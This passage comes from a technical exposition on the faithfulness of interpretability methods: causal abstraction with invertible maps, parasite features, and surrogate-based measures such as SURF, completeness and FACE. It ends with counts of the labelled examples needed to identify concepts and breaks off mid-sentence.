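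If the shapes are numbered from 1 to 8, φ can turn the representation of shape i into the pair (i, i). The first entry identifies the shape, so it determines v. After a swap, the pair is (j, i), where j is the source shape and i is the base shape. If the two shapes differ, no ordinary input produces this pair, so the map's builder can choose where φ⁻¹ sends it. The builder works out what the algorithm would answer and picks an unused representation that makes the later layers give that answer.

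Suppose the base is a large blue square and the source is a small blue circle. The network answers "no" for both. The source has v = 0, and a large shape with v = 0 must be red, so the algorithm answers "yes" after the swap. The builder sends this pair to a representation that yields "yes". Once the builder has done this for all 56 mixed pairs, the accuracy is 100%, even though the network has no variable v and the table contains the whole algorithm.

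The general proof needs the same assumptions. Different inputs must have different representations so that every entry of φ(M) can identify the input. Countably many inputs produce only countably many mixtures, while each output has uncountably many representations, so there is always an unused representation with the right output for each mixture. The network must solve the task because an unchanged pair maps back to its original representation, where φ cannot correct a mistake.

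### What maps can learn in practice

Such a map might exist but be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds. The identity map leaves M unchanged, so the search is over individual neurons. An orthogonal map rotates or reflects M, which allows a variable to occupy any set of directions. A reversible network, built from steps similar to the coupling layers of a normalizing flow, can also bend the space.

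The first task was hierarchical equality. An input consists of four groups of four numbers, and the answer is "true" if the first two groups match each other and the last two do too, or if neither pair matches. A small network with three layers of 16 neurons learned this almost perfectly. With orthogonal maps, accuracy for an algorithm that checks the two pairs separately was much lower in the third layer. With reversible networks as the maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, which removed the drop that might have suggested that the network holds the two results early on and merges them later. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the most powerful map exceeded 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

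A related task can be solved by two algorithms that give identical outputs but different intermediate results: "(a and b) or (b and c)" and "b and (a or c)". Orthogonal maps matched the second algorithm better, especially in the later layers, where their accuracy for the first approached 50%. Reversible networks matched both almost perfectly. Analysts want the test for cases like this, where the outputs don't show which algorithm the network uses, but with reversible networks the test could not distinguish the two.

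Sutter and colleagues then studied Pythia, a family of language models, on a task called indirect object identification. In a text where Juana and Kristi find a mango, the words "Kristi gave it to" should be followed by "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Replacing its value with the other pattern should switch the predicted name.

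Of the models tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn this task, but reversible networks found matches for all sizes, including the 31-million and 70-million models. For randomly initialised models of every size, the match was perfect. The small models were harder to match after training than before, possibly because late training confines their representations to fewer directions. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. The results were fairly robust when Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five separately trained copies of the 410-million model, though one copy never learned the task and they found no good map for another.

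Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm for the equality task that copies the first group of numbers and compares it with the second only at the end. For this algorithm, all three kinds of map stayed at about 50%. The theorem covers this algorithm too, so they looked for a violated assumption, but found no two inputs with the same representation among 1.28 million. The problem seems to be precision, because inputs that agree on both equalities have extremely similar representations, which φ would have to separate to recover the first group. A reversible network fitted over 99% of the training swaps when there were only 1,000, but never exceeded 55% on the full training set.

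A map of limited size cannot find everything that the theorem allows, which is somewhat reassuring. For the same reason, a failed search is weak evidence that the information is absent.

Training made the matches easier to find. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer reversible network had nearly perfect accuracy from random initialization onwards. Maps of one or two layers reached similar accuracy only as training advanced, and an orthogonal map came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model. The model began to learn the task around step 3,000, and the orthogonal map's accuracy roughly followed the model's progress.

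### Who does the computing?

The rule from the previous section, output = g(T⁻¹(Ĥ)), still gives the right output for every ordinary input. But T⁻¹ is part of the rule, and a powerful T⁻¹ can contain the computation that is attributed to the network in the explanation.

The random Pythia models are the clearest case, because they had not been trained to tell ABAB from ABBA. So φ had to learn to recognise the pattern, and φ⁻¹ had to find a representation from which the random later layers would produce the right name. The network mainly kept the information in the sentence intact. Marconato and colleagues regard this same losslessness as a basis for faithfulness, but here it lets the map succeed with a network that does nothing relevant. An invertible map therefore supports claims about what information M contains, but it does not on its own show that the network works out a concept and then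 uses it.

A score above the network's own accuracy on the task is a warning sign, because the difference must come from the map. Sutter and colleagues found such scores even with some orthogonal maps.

In milder cases it is hard to tell whether the network or the map computes the concept. The map for the XOR code performs a single XOR to get "red". An analyst could say either that the network stores redness in a slightly awkward form and the map decodes it, or that the network stores "red XOR square" and the map computes redness. The swaps score 100% on either reading. This is a small version of what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma: the test proves nothing without a restriction on φ, but there is no agreed principle for how much φ may compute.

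### Restricting the map to linear ones

Analysts usually restrict the map to be linear. This restriction rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a network encodes each piece of information in a linear subspace, meaning a direction, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. An orthogonal map can isolate such a subspace but cannot compute an XOR, so much less of what it finds could be the result of its own computation rather than the network's. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* advises analysts to use linear maps when they have reason to believe the hypothesis for the concepts they are studying.

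The hypothesis has exceptions. Sutter and colleagues cite findings that recurrent networks store sequences non-linearly and that a non-linear probe recovers the grammatical structure of sentences better than a linear one. Other researchers found that language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. The circle is less of a problem for the hypothesis because it lies in a plane, which a linear map can isolate even though no single direction orders the days. An encoding like the XOR code would be a real exception, because an analyst who used only linear maps would miss "red" even if the network relied on it.

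Linear maps can also be too permissive. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how to join two unrelated parts of a network into a concept that the network does not use. This requires one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output. The paper's example is an absurd grammatical rule by which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". A language model that handles singular and plural correctly would behave the same if it were given an extra neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections.

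Suppose a representation is (gender, number), with gender −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine, and the later layers choose "is" if number is negative and "are" if it is positive. The singular subjects "the man" and "the woman" might be (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). Let φ rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that its entries are (gender + number)/√2 and (gender − number)/√2. Swapping the first entry from "the woman" into "the man" and mapping back gives (0, 0.5), and the model outputs "are". The opposite swap gives (0, −1.5), and the model outputs "is". With only a rotation, each swap between a man and a woman produces the verb that the absurd rule predicts, even though the later layers ignore the gender neuron.

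The paper proves that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever a network has both sorts of direction and the inputs are separated well enough along them. It also reports finding such maps in ordinary models, with no artificial neuron. The maps in these experiments rotated M and then applied a more general linear map to only two of the resulting coordinates. In Pythia-1b, they made the subject's gender control the verb's number. Pure rotations had a weaker effect.

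The second experiment is more worrying because the model could plausibly have used the concept. Llama 3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a hypothesis from an earlier benchmark was that it might compute a "carry the one" variable. If so, swapping "no carry" into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The slightly extended linear map produced such changes with high accuracy. But when Sutter, Yao and colleagues deleted the two-dimensional plane that the map used, the model still answered 98.8% of the sums correctly, compared with 99.1% before. Deleting random planes left it at 99.12% on average. The model evidently relied little on the plane for addition, although the researchers acknowledge that networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

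The researchers found further evidence by moving representations to points all over the plane and plotting how the output changed. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the carry variable, inputs with and without a carry both lay in a region where the answer did not change, and the direction separating them was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer.

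Whether such features are unfaithful still depends partly on the definition. Makelov and colleagues earlier called a related effect an illusion because it relied on directions that the later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues replied that using such directions is not wrong in itself. *Parasite Features* instead places the fault in connecting two "causally independent" directions, but defines that phrase only informally. The gender rule is an easy case because nobody would expect a competent model to follow it. For the carry variable, the judgment depends on the deletion test and the picture.

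### Asking for new inputs

A lookup table should fail on inputs it does not list. Geiger and colleagues argue that generalization and prediction are the best ways to explore which mappings to allow, and Sutter and colleagues likewise describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

The learned maps generalised to held-out data. Both the figure of over 80% for the random network in the equality task and the near-perfect matches with the Pythia models come from such data. However, the test sentences in the Pythia experiments reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a working map for the random 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the reversible network remained perfect and the orthogonal map did reasonably well.

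This is the best evidence in the experiments that a swap test can separate a trained network from a random one even with a powerful map, but it comes from one model and one task. The equality experiments had no comparable test, since their new inputs were random numbers drawn the same way as the old ones. Passing on new inputs also doesn't rule out a parasite, since the gender rule works for any new noun that the model places on the correct side of the gender direction.

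No finite set of tests can prove that a network also matches an algorithm on untested inputs. The discussion of *A Small Foundational Puzzle for Causal Theories of Mechanistic Interpretability*, a LessWrong post, includes a simple construction that starts with a network that matches an algorithm on the tested inputs and changes how it computes its output on some other input. The network behaves as before on every tested input, but the match fails once the other input is included. Analysts have to assume that networks are not built like this.

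### Controls and the price of complexity

Researchers debated much the same question about probes. A powerful probe may learn to compute a property from M instead of finding it there, and high accuracy does not distinguish the two. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks, in which each word is given an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. The gap between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task indicates how much of the real-task accuracy comes from the representation.

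A randomly initialised network can serve a similar purpose in swap tests. With eight-layer reversible networks as the map, the random and the trained Pythia-410M both scored nearly 100%, so the score is not evidence of what the model learned in training. With an orthogonal map, the gap between the two was large. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis for this task, but that they cannot justify it formally.

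A random network is a less suitable control for parasites, because a parasite needs a direction that steers the output in a meaningful way, and training may create that direction. A better control is an absurd algorithm, such as one in which gender controls the verb's number. If a type of map can fit that algorithm, its success with a carry variable should count for little until other evidence supports it.

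Another remedy is to charge the map for its complexity. Voita and Titov (2020) did this for probes by counting the bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the representations. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in order and repeatedly retrains the probe on those already sent. The cost is

L = Σₜ −log₂ p(yₜ | Mₜ, earlier examples)

where p is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label yₜ. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well runs up a high cost, even if its final accuracy is excellent.

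The same sum could score an invertible map, with yₜ as the algorithm's output after a swap. It would probably penalize the maps for random networks. For the random 31-million-parameter Pythia model, the map's training error stayed high until about 6,000 steps of 256 swaps each, then dropped suddenly, so the first 1.5 million or so swaps would add a lot to the sum.

Penalizing complexity works best against lookup tables. It would do less against a map that performs a short computation, because short computations take few bits to describe. The XOR that produces "red" is one line long, and the parasite in the gender example is a single rotation. There is also no set number of bits above which a result should be credited to the map instead of the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* notes that the debate about probes never settled how to trade accuracy against complexity, and it leaves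 that choice to be made case by case for swap tests.

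## How faithful are the maps that explainers use in practice?

Few explainers use a reversible network as their map. Most use a far simpler map, which cannot itself perform much of the computation of the network being explained, but which loses part of M. An explanation based on such a map may omit something the network relies on, and researchers disagree about how to measure the omission.

### What each map discards

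The table shows how the common methods compute a concept value, ĥⱼ, from M. The vector vⱼ is the direction of concept j.

| Method | Concept value | What the values leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Concept activation vectors (TCAV) | ĥⱼ = M · vⱼ | Everything in M at right angles to all the vⱼ |
| Concept activation regions | ĥⱼ = 1 if M lies in region Rⱼ, otherwise 0 | Where M lies inside or outside the region |
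| k-means (ACE) | ĥⱼ = 1 if vⱼ is the cluster centre nearest to M, otherwise 0 | How M differs from that centre |
| Principal component analysis | ĥⱼ = M · vⱼ, with the vⱼ at right angles | The directions in which M varies least |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (ICE, CRAFT) | the ĥⱼ ≥ 0 that minimise ‖M − Σⱼ ĥⱼvⱼ‖² | Whatever non-negative sums of the vⱼ cannot reach |
| Sparse autoencoder | ĥⱼ = max(0, vⱼ · M + bⱼ), with few ĥⱼ above 0 | The reconstruction error |

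TCAV loses further information when it turns these directions into a score, because it counts only how often S, the response of the class score to the concept, is positive. If S is 0.01 for 90 zebra pictures and −5 for another 10, the TCAV score for "striped" is 0.9, although the average response is about −0.49. Kim and colleagues mention that an analyst could use a measure that includes the size of S. The problem is worse at the last layer, where the class score is usually a weighted sum of the numbers in M. S is then the same for every picture, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

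Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) raise two more objections in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. First, S measures the effect of a tiny step, so it can miss concepts that matter only in combination, as in an XOR. Second, even ten concepts with high TCAV scores may be far too few to account for the prediction.

A flat boundary also cannot isolate every concept, as "red" in the XOR code showed. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) therefore replaces the direction with a region whose boundary may curve. It reports that regions fit the spread of a concept's examples better than vectors do, and that their explanations agree better with human annotations. But the earlier dilemma returns, because a flexible enough boundary can compute a concept that the network itself does not.

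ACE and CRAFT are two methods that need no labels. ACE cuts images into segments, clusters the segments' activations and ranks the clusters by TCAV score. CRAFT factorises the activations of image crops in the same way as ICE, Zhang and colleagues' method, and splits the resulting concepts into sub-concepts. It ranks them by Sobol indices, which estimate how much of the variation in the output each concept accounts for.

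Fel and colleagues measured the decompositions' reconstruction error in three image classifiers, using 16,000 images for each of ten classes. Relative to the size of the activations, the error was 0.54 to 0.73 for principal components, 0.57 to 0.75 for non-negative factorisation and 0.66 to 0.84 for k-means. Principal components had the lowest error, as expected, but their directions changed the most when extracted from different subsets of the images. Their reconstructions can also contain negative activations in layers that never produce them.

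The difference between M and a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it is exactly what the concepts miss. But the size of that difference is a poor guide to how much it affects the class scores. An error of 0.1 along a direction that the next layer multiplies by 50 changes a class score by 5, while an error of 3 along a direction with weight 0 has no effect.

Researchers who study language models often deal with this by replacing M with the reconstruction, running the remaining layers and measuring how far the output distribution shifts or how much worse the model predicts the next word. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) accepts these measurements for ranking autoencoders, but objects that a given rise in loss has no absolute meaning, so a single figure can't establish whether an autoencoder is faithful enough to trust.

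### Surrogates, and what a powerful one can hide

A user never sees the reconstruction. The user sees some concept values and some weights, and has to get from them to the output. To test whether that is possible, an evaluator picks a surrogate, s, which predicts the output from the explanation, and a distance, d, between two outputs. Kumar and Ahuja define unfaithfulness as the value of

d(network's output, s(explanation))

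added up over all inputs, which in practice means averaged over a test set. Zero means that the surrogate reproduces the network exactly. The definition places no limit on s, so the evaluator's choice of surrogate can decide the result.

Take a network that sorts shapes into two classes, A and B, and chooses A when its score is positive. The score is 2 if the shape is red or square but not both, and −2 otherwise. An explainer reads both concepts correctly and shows the user a weight of 4 for "red", a weight of 4 for "square" and a constant of −2. One surrogate simply adds up what the user sees. The other is a small trained network that receives the two concept values and learns

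4 · red + 4 · square − 2 − 8 · max(0, red + square − 1)

| Red | Square | Network's score | Sum of the displayed weights | Trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 (B) | −2 (B) | −2 (B) |
| 0 | 1 | 2 (A) | 2 (A) | 2 (A) |
| 1 | 0 | 2 (A) | 2 (A) | 2 (A) |
| 1 | 1 | −2 (B) | 6 (A) | −2 (B) |

With the trained surrogate, the explanation gets a perfect score. But a user who sees two large weights in favour of A for a red square expects the network to predict A with more confidence than for any other shape, and the network predicts B. The surrogate's last term corrects this mistake, but the explanation omits that term. The trained surrogate also does not use the displayed weights, so the score would still be perfect if the explainer replaced them with −5 and 0.

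### Completeness

Yeh and colleagues proposed the best-known measure with a trained component. They call a set of concepts complete if its values are enough to recover the prediction, and define

completeness = (a − r) / (n − r)

where n is the network's accuracy, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and a is the best accuracy that anyone could reach from the concept values. To estimate a, they train a read-out, a two-layer network with 500 hidden units, which turns the concept values back into a representation. The black box's own later layers then process that representation. Yeh and colleagues chose this design over an entirely new network because it takes the black box's weights into account and is cheaper to train.

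Completeness is measured for a set of concepts as a whole. If the output is the XOR of m independent yes-or-no concepts, knowing all but one of them predicts the output no better than chance, so their completeness is 0, while all m together have a completeness of 1. Completeness therefore shows that a concept is missing, which TCAV would not. Yeh and colleagues also built ConceptSHAP, which searches for directions with high completeness and divides the credit among them using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

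The trained read-out can give an explanation a higher completeness score than it deserves. In the two-class example, "red" and "square" are correctly scored as complete because they carry the needed information, but they stay complete whatever weights the user sees. Random directions can also be complete, even if nobody could name any of them. If there are as many directions as there are numbers in M, their values almost always determine M, so a good enough read-out can restore it. Completeness also compares the read-out and the network with the true labels rather than with each other. If both were right 90% of the time but made mistakes on different pictures, completeness would still be 1.

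A formula in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) exposes another route. It covers the simplest case, with one concept c and an output h that each take the values 1 and −1, and measures accuracy against the network's own predictions:

a = ½ + ½ · Σ |average of h when c = ℓ| · P(c = ℓ), summed over ℓ = 1 and ℓ = −1

Suppose the network outputs 1 for 90% of images, whether or not the concept is present. The average of h is then 0.8 in both cases, and a = 0.9 because the read-out always outputs 1. The concept is irrelevant to the network's output, so completeness should be 0. It is 0 if r is the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer, but if r is the accuracy of a coin toss, it is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

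### A surrogate simple enough for the user

Kumar and Ahuja found that nearly every new explainer that discovers concepts without labels came with a new test of faithfulness. They sorted these tests into two groups and rejected both.

In most of the tests, researchers delete the most important concepts and treat a large drop in accuracy as a sign of faithfulness. Kumar and Ahuja object that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. Setting its value to zero, or painting over its pixels in grey, may leave part of it in place or damage other concepts. The altered input or representation may also be unlike anything the network has processed, so the network's response may not reflect how it handles ordinary inputs. They cite work in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on such unnatural inputs so that explanations no longer revealed features it still used.

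The other two tests use surrogates. ICE's test rebuilds M from the concept values and runs the network's last layer on the result. ConceptSHAP's test does the same with its trained read-out. Kumar and Ahuja argue that a surrogate should represent how a person would reason from the explanation to a prediction, and that neither of these surrogates does. Both tests also ignore the weights shown to the user and measure errors only on the correct or predicted class.

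Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness or SURF, multiplies and adds. For class i, with concept values ĥₖ and displayed weights αᵢₖ, the predicted score is

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ · ĥₖ

A classifier's last layer also has this form. It multiplies M by a vector fᵢ for each class, which is equivalent to using one concept direction per class, fᵢ/‖fᵢ‖, with weight ‖fᵢ‖. SURF therefore needs no training. It measures the average absolute error in the class scores and half the sum of the absolute errors in the class probabilities. If the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the probability error is 0.3, even though both give the first class the higher probability.

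Nobody knows the true faithfulness of an ordinary explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on artificial explanations that they could rank by faithfulness in advance. They used a ResNet-50 retrained on the 101 object classes of the Caltech-101 dataset. The exact explanation copies the directions and weights of the network's last layer. A second keeps the directions but has random weights, and in a third both are random. Each cell below gives the share of images on which the surrogate and the network choose the same class, followed by the probability error.

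| Surrogate | Exact | Random weights | Random weights and directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's | 9.0%, 0.865 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.6%, 0.125 |
| ICE's | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 | 3.3%, 0.882 |
| SURF | 100%, 0.000 | 97.5%, 0.862 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

ConceptSHAP's surrogate, which has about a million trained parameters, scored a random explanation far above an exact one. ICE's surrogate did not distinguish correct weights from random ones. Only SURF ranked the three explanations correctly. The test somewhat favours SURF because the exact explanation has the form that SURF assumes, but the other two methods should still have scored the exact explanation above the random one.

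Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven explainers, allowing each five concepts per class. CDISCO finds its directions using a method related to principal component analysis. MCD and HU-MCD let a concept occupy several dimensions instead of one, and HU-MCD also uses a model that divides images into meaningful segments. The rank correlation in the table is 1 if the surrogate ranks the 101 classes in the same order as the network and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

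| Explainer | Error in class scores | Probability error | Same top class | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |

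Even the sparse autoencoder, the best of the seven, put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. It also did best on two other classifiers, but its surrogate chose the network's class for only 62% and 72% of the images, with probability errors of 0.567 and 0.226. On a network that detects attributes of faces, MCD did best, matching 96.6% of the network's answers, compared with 81.9% for the autoencoder. On a network that estimates age, the autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network by an average of 3.67 years, and CDISCO's by 32.6.

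Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven is faithful. SURF sets no threshold for faithfulness, so this is a judgment. It is harsh for age, because the network's own estimates were off by 5.14 years.

The measure also uses weights as multipliers, which some explainers' weights were not meant to be. ICE's weights are TCAV scores and CRAFT's are Sobol indices, and both were meant only to show how important a concept is. Weights on the wrong scale can produce class scores that are too close together, even when the right class scores highest. This probably explains part of CRAFT's result, in which the surrogate usually chose the right class but the probability error was close to that of a random explanation. It cannot explain all of it, because rescaling all the scores by one factor would leave their order unchanged, and CRAFT's order for the 101 classes was almost unrelated to the network's.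 Kumar and Ahuja would answer that people shown a list of weighted concepts will weigh them accordingly, whatever the method's inventors intended.

They offer two reasons for the poor results. Most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class. For example, the concepts for "rabbit" describe a picture of a piano badly, so the surrogate's "rabbit" score for that picture is wrong. The methods also seldom try to reproduce the class scores. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD can account for the full score only by including a residual, which can't appear in the explanation because it has no meaning for the user.

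Using more concepts did not reliably improve faithfulness. As the number of concepts grew, CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the two errors, and the sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both had few concepts, although it had been introduced as generally better, based on a deletion test.

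SURF applies only to the last layer, where the step from M to the class scores is a weighted sum. The path from an earlier layer to the output is not linear, so even a correct list of concepts could fail a linear test. Most of the computation that people want explained happens before the last layer, but Kumar and Ahuja leave extending SURF to earlier layers for future work.

### Training concepts to preserve the prediction

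An explainer could also take the network's predictions into account while it looks for concepts. *FACE* starts from non-negative factorisation and adds a penalty for changing the output. With A for the matrix of activations, U for the concept values and W for the concept directions, it minimises

½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q)

Here p and q are the class probabilities that the network's last layer computes from A and from the reconstruction UWᵀ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two agree and grows as they separate, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in the output:

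‖p − q‖₁ ≤ √(2 · KL(p ‖ q))

The left side is the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities. *FACE* compares the method with ICE and CRAFT, giving each 25 concepts per class, on images that the network had classified correctly. They came from ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, five classes of COCO, which shows everyday scenes, and four attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. These are the results for ResNet-34:

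| Dataset | Divergence: ICE | Divergence: CRAFT | Divergence: FACE | Reconstruction error: ICE | Reconstruction error: CRAFT | Reconstruction error: FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.296 | 0.451 | 0.497 |
| COCO | 0.596 | 0.600 | 0.458 | 0.308 | 0.457 | 0.462 |
| CelebA | 0.212 | 0.110 | 0.021 | 0.148 | 0.498 | 0.375 |

ICE reconstructed the activations best on all three datasets, but on ImageNet and CelebA it also changed the network's predictions most. So a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that a set of concepts preserves what the network does. For the COCO class "train", the network still recognised only 40% of the images from CRAFT's reconstruction, but all of them from FACE's.

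Under this bound, a divergence of 0.220 allows the absolute differences to add up to √0.44, or about 0.66, so up to a third of the probability could move to other classes. The limit is nearly half for COCO and about a tenth for CelebA. The actual shifts may be much smaller. FACE's low divergence is expected, because the method minimises it.

Deletion and insertion tests give a more independent comparison. In the deletion test, a higher score means that accuracy falls faster as the top concepts are removed. FACE scored 0.891 on ImageNet, compared with 0.752 for CRAFT and 0.484 for ICE. In the same order, the scores were 0.894, 0.691 and 0.632 on COCO, and 0.635, 0.604 and 0.365 on CelebA. FACE also did best in the insertion test, which starts from an empty representation and puts the top concepts back. But Kumar and Ahuja consider these tests unreliable, and they did not include FACE in their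 own comparison. The divergence has the same weakness as ICE's surrogate, because it depends on the reconstruction and not on the weights the user sees.

The best penalty strength, λ, varied by dataset. On ImageNet and COCO, a very small λ helped, but values of 1,000 or more sharply reduced the deletion and insertion scores. On CelebA, with only four classes to match, the scores kept improving until λ reached about 100,000.

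### Faithful and readable concepts in language models

In language models, researchers had already compared faithfulness with how easily people understand the concepts. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, measured both in Pythia-70M for 100 random neurons and 100 random sparse-autoencoder concepts. For faithfulness, they either moved M slightly along a concept's direction or removed the direction altogether, replacing M with

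M − ((v · M) / (v · v)) · v

and recorded how much the model's output changed. For readability, they collected the words that activate a concept most and measured how similar in meaning those words are. The best version of this measure agreed fairly well with three human raters.

They also checked whether each measure gave consistent results when repeated and when applied to different portions of the text. Four measures failed, including a popular one in which a language model writes a description of a concept and then tries to predict from it where the concept is active. The faithfulness measures that passed correlated with one another at only about 0.5, which fits Shanklin and colleagues' finding that measures with the same name can assess different claims.

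The correlation between faithfulness and readability was even lower, from 0.0 to 0.3, so a concept that looks clear to a reader is hardly more likely than an obscure one to have a large effect on the output. Sparse autoencoders scored higher than single neurons on both measures. Li and colleagues used TCAV to train a direction with harmful questions as the labelled examples. It scored higher than the average autoencoder concept on both measures, but this compared one hand-picked concept with a hundred random ones.

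Removing a direction is a form of deletion, so Kumar and Ahuja's later criticism also applies here. The measure also scores one concept at a time, so it shows that a direction affects the output, but not whether the full list of concepts accounts for the output. A surrogate or a completeness score tests the full list.

### The names do not enter the score

SURF uses the concept values and their weights, completeness uses the values, and FACE's penalty uses the reconstruction. None of them uses the words attached to the concepts. SURF finds no error in the exact explanation in Kumar and Ahuja's test, even though a user would learn little from its words. That explanation has one direction per class, so the natural name for the direction behind "rabbit" is "rabbit", and the user learns only that the network chose "rabbit" because the picture scored high on "rabbit".

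Kumar and Ahuja recommend reporting SURF together with a separate study of interpretability. *FACE* includes no user study and acknowledges that its penalty's effect on how well people understand the concepts is unknown. This matters because the penalty changes which concepts rank highest. For pictures of rabbits, CRAFT's top concept is the head and FACE's is the fur, though people chose both names by looking at image crops.

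Readability scores don't show whether a concept has the right name either. Li and colleagues' raters judged whether a concept's strongest words belonged together, which they could do without agreeing on the concept's name or boundaries. Suppose the crops for a direction show zebras standing in tall grass, and one user names the direction "stripes" while another names it "tall grass". SURF, completeness and the divergence in *FACE* are the same for both names. To find out which name is right, someone has to show the network labelled images of stripes without grass and grass without stripes.

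## Why can recovering human concepts take exponentially many labelled examples?

To separate "stripes" from "tall grass" completely, a user needs four kinds of picture, showing both, only stripes, only grass, and neither. Every further yes-or-no concept doubles the number of kinds. The number of labelled examples an explainer needs depends on how much it can infer about the other kinds from a label for one.

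Marconato and colleagues describe a case in which the user has ℓ yes-or-no concepts, each of which can change while the others stay fixed. An invertible, possibly complicated map connects M to these concepts, but M is not aligned with them. They write that matching the two "might take up to" 2^ℓ labelled examples, because someone has to find the correct permutation from M to H. If M is aligned, the number grows only in proportion to ℓ, since one intervention per concept is enough to find the element of M that changes with it.

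They give a one-line reason for each figure and no proof. The derivation below is not from their paper.

### Counting the maps that still fit

A joint state is one combination of values for all the concepts, such as "red, not square, large". There are N = 2^ℓ of them. An invertible map gives each state its own pattern in M. If the analyst knows nothing else about the map, the first pattern could stand for any of the N states, the next for any of the remaining N − 1, and so on. The number of candidate maps is therefore

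N! = N · (N − 1) · … · 1

A labelled example pairs one pattern with its state and leaves all the other pairings open. After k labelled examples of different states, (N − k)! maps still fit. For the three shape concepts, N is 8:

| Different states labelled | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps that still fit | 40,320 | 5,040 | 720 | 120 | 24 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

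Suppose an analyst of the reshuffled code has labelled every shape except the large blue square and the large red square. The analyst can't tell which of the two remaining patterns, 111 and 100, means "red". A seventh label identifies both, the second by elimination. The analyst therefore needs labels for 2^ℓ − 1 different states to be certain. Without the requirement that the explainer's map be invertible, the analyst can't infer the last pattern by elimination and needs labels for all 2^ℓ states.

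Choosing the examples carefully does not help, because no state reveals more than any other. Asking other kinds of questions would not help much either. For ten concepts, there are 1,024! possible maps, about 2 to the power 8,769, so identifying one takes at least 8,769 yes-or-no answers. Each labelled example gives ten such answers, so even if the analyst could replace each example with any ten yes-or-no questions about the map, identifying it would take at least 877 rounds.

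### A published count for a related problem

The same three researchers had published a similar count a few months earlier. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, studied models in which a neural network recognises concepts and a fixed logical rule derives the answer from them. They asked how many ways of assigning concepts to inputs would produce only correct answers. If S_y is the number of joint states that lead to answer y, and the training data include labels for ν_y of them, the number of lossless assignments is

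(S_y − ν_y)!, multiplied over all answers y

If there is only one possible answer, this reduces to (N − k)!. They conclude that the amount of concept supervision needed grows linearly with the number of concept combinations, and therefore exponentially with the number of concepts.

Their formula also shows that knowing the rule only slightly reduces the number of labels needed. For three bits and the rule "is the number of ones odd?", four states lead to each answer, so the rule cuts the number of possible lossless assignments from 40,320 to 4! · 4! = 576. But each group of four states still needs three labels, so the total falls only from seven to six. For ten concepts, it would fall from 1,023 to 1,022. When they trained a network on the three-bit task without concept labels, it gave the right answers and kept enough information to reconstruct its input, but it learned the wrong concepts.

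*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives a more familiar example, a driving model that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A model that systematically mistakes each for the other still stops at all the right times, even if its training data contain every combination of the two. The analyst of a black box is usually worse off than the designers of such models, because the designers start with the rule in human terms, which the analyst has to get from the explanation.

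### Reordering the states or reordering the elements

The "permutation" in Marconato and colleagues' claim must be a permutation of the 2^ℓ joint states, though the word often means only a reordering of the ℓ elements of M. If the map can only reorder the elements and invert some of them, there are ℓ! · 2^ℓ candidates (48 for the shapes and about 3.7 billion for ten concepts), but a few labelled examples are enough to find the right one.

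Three examples suffice for the reordered code:

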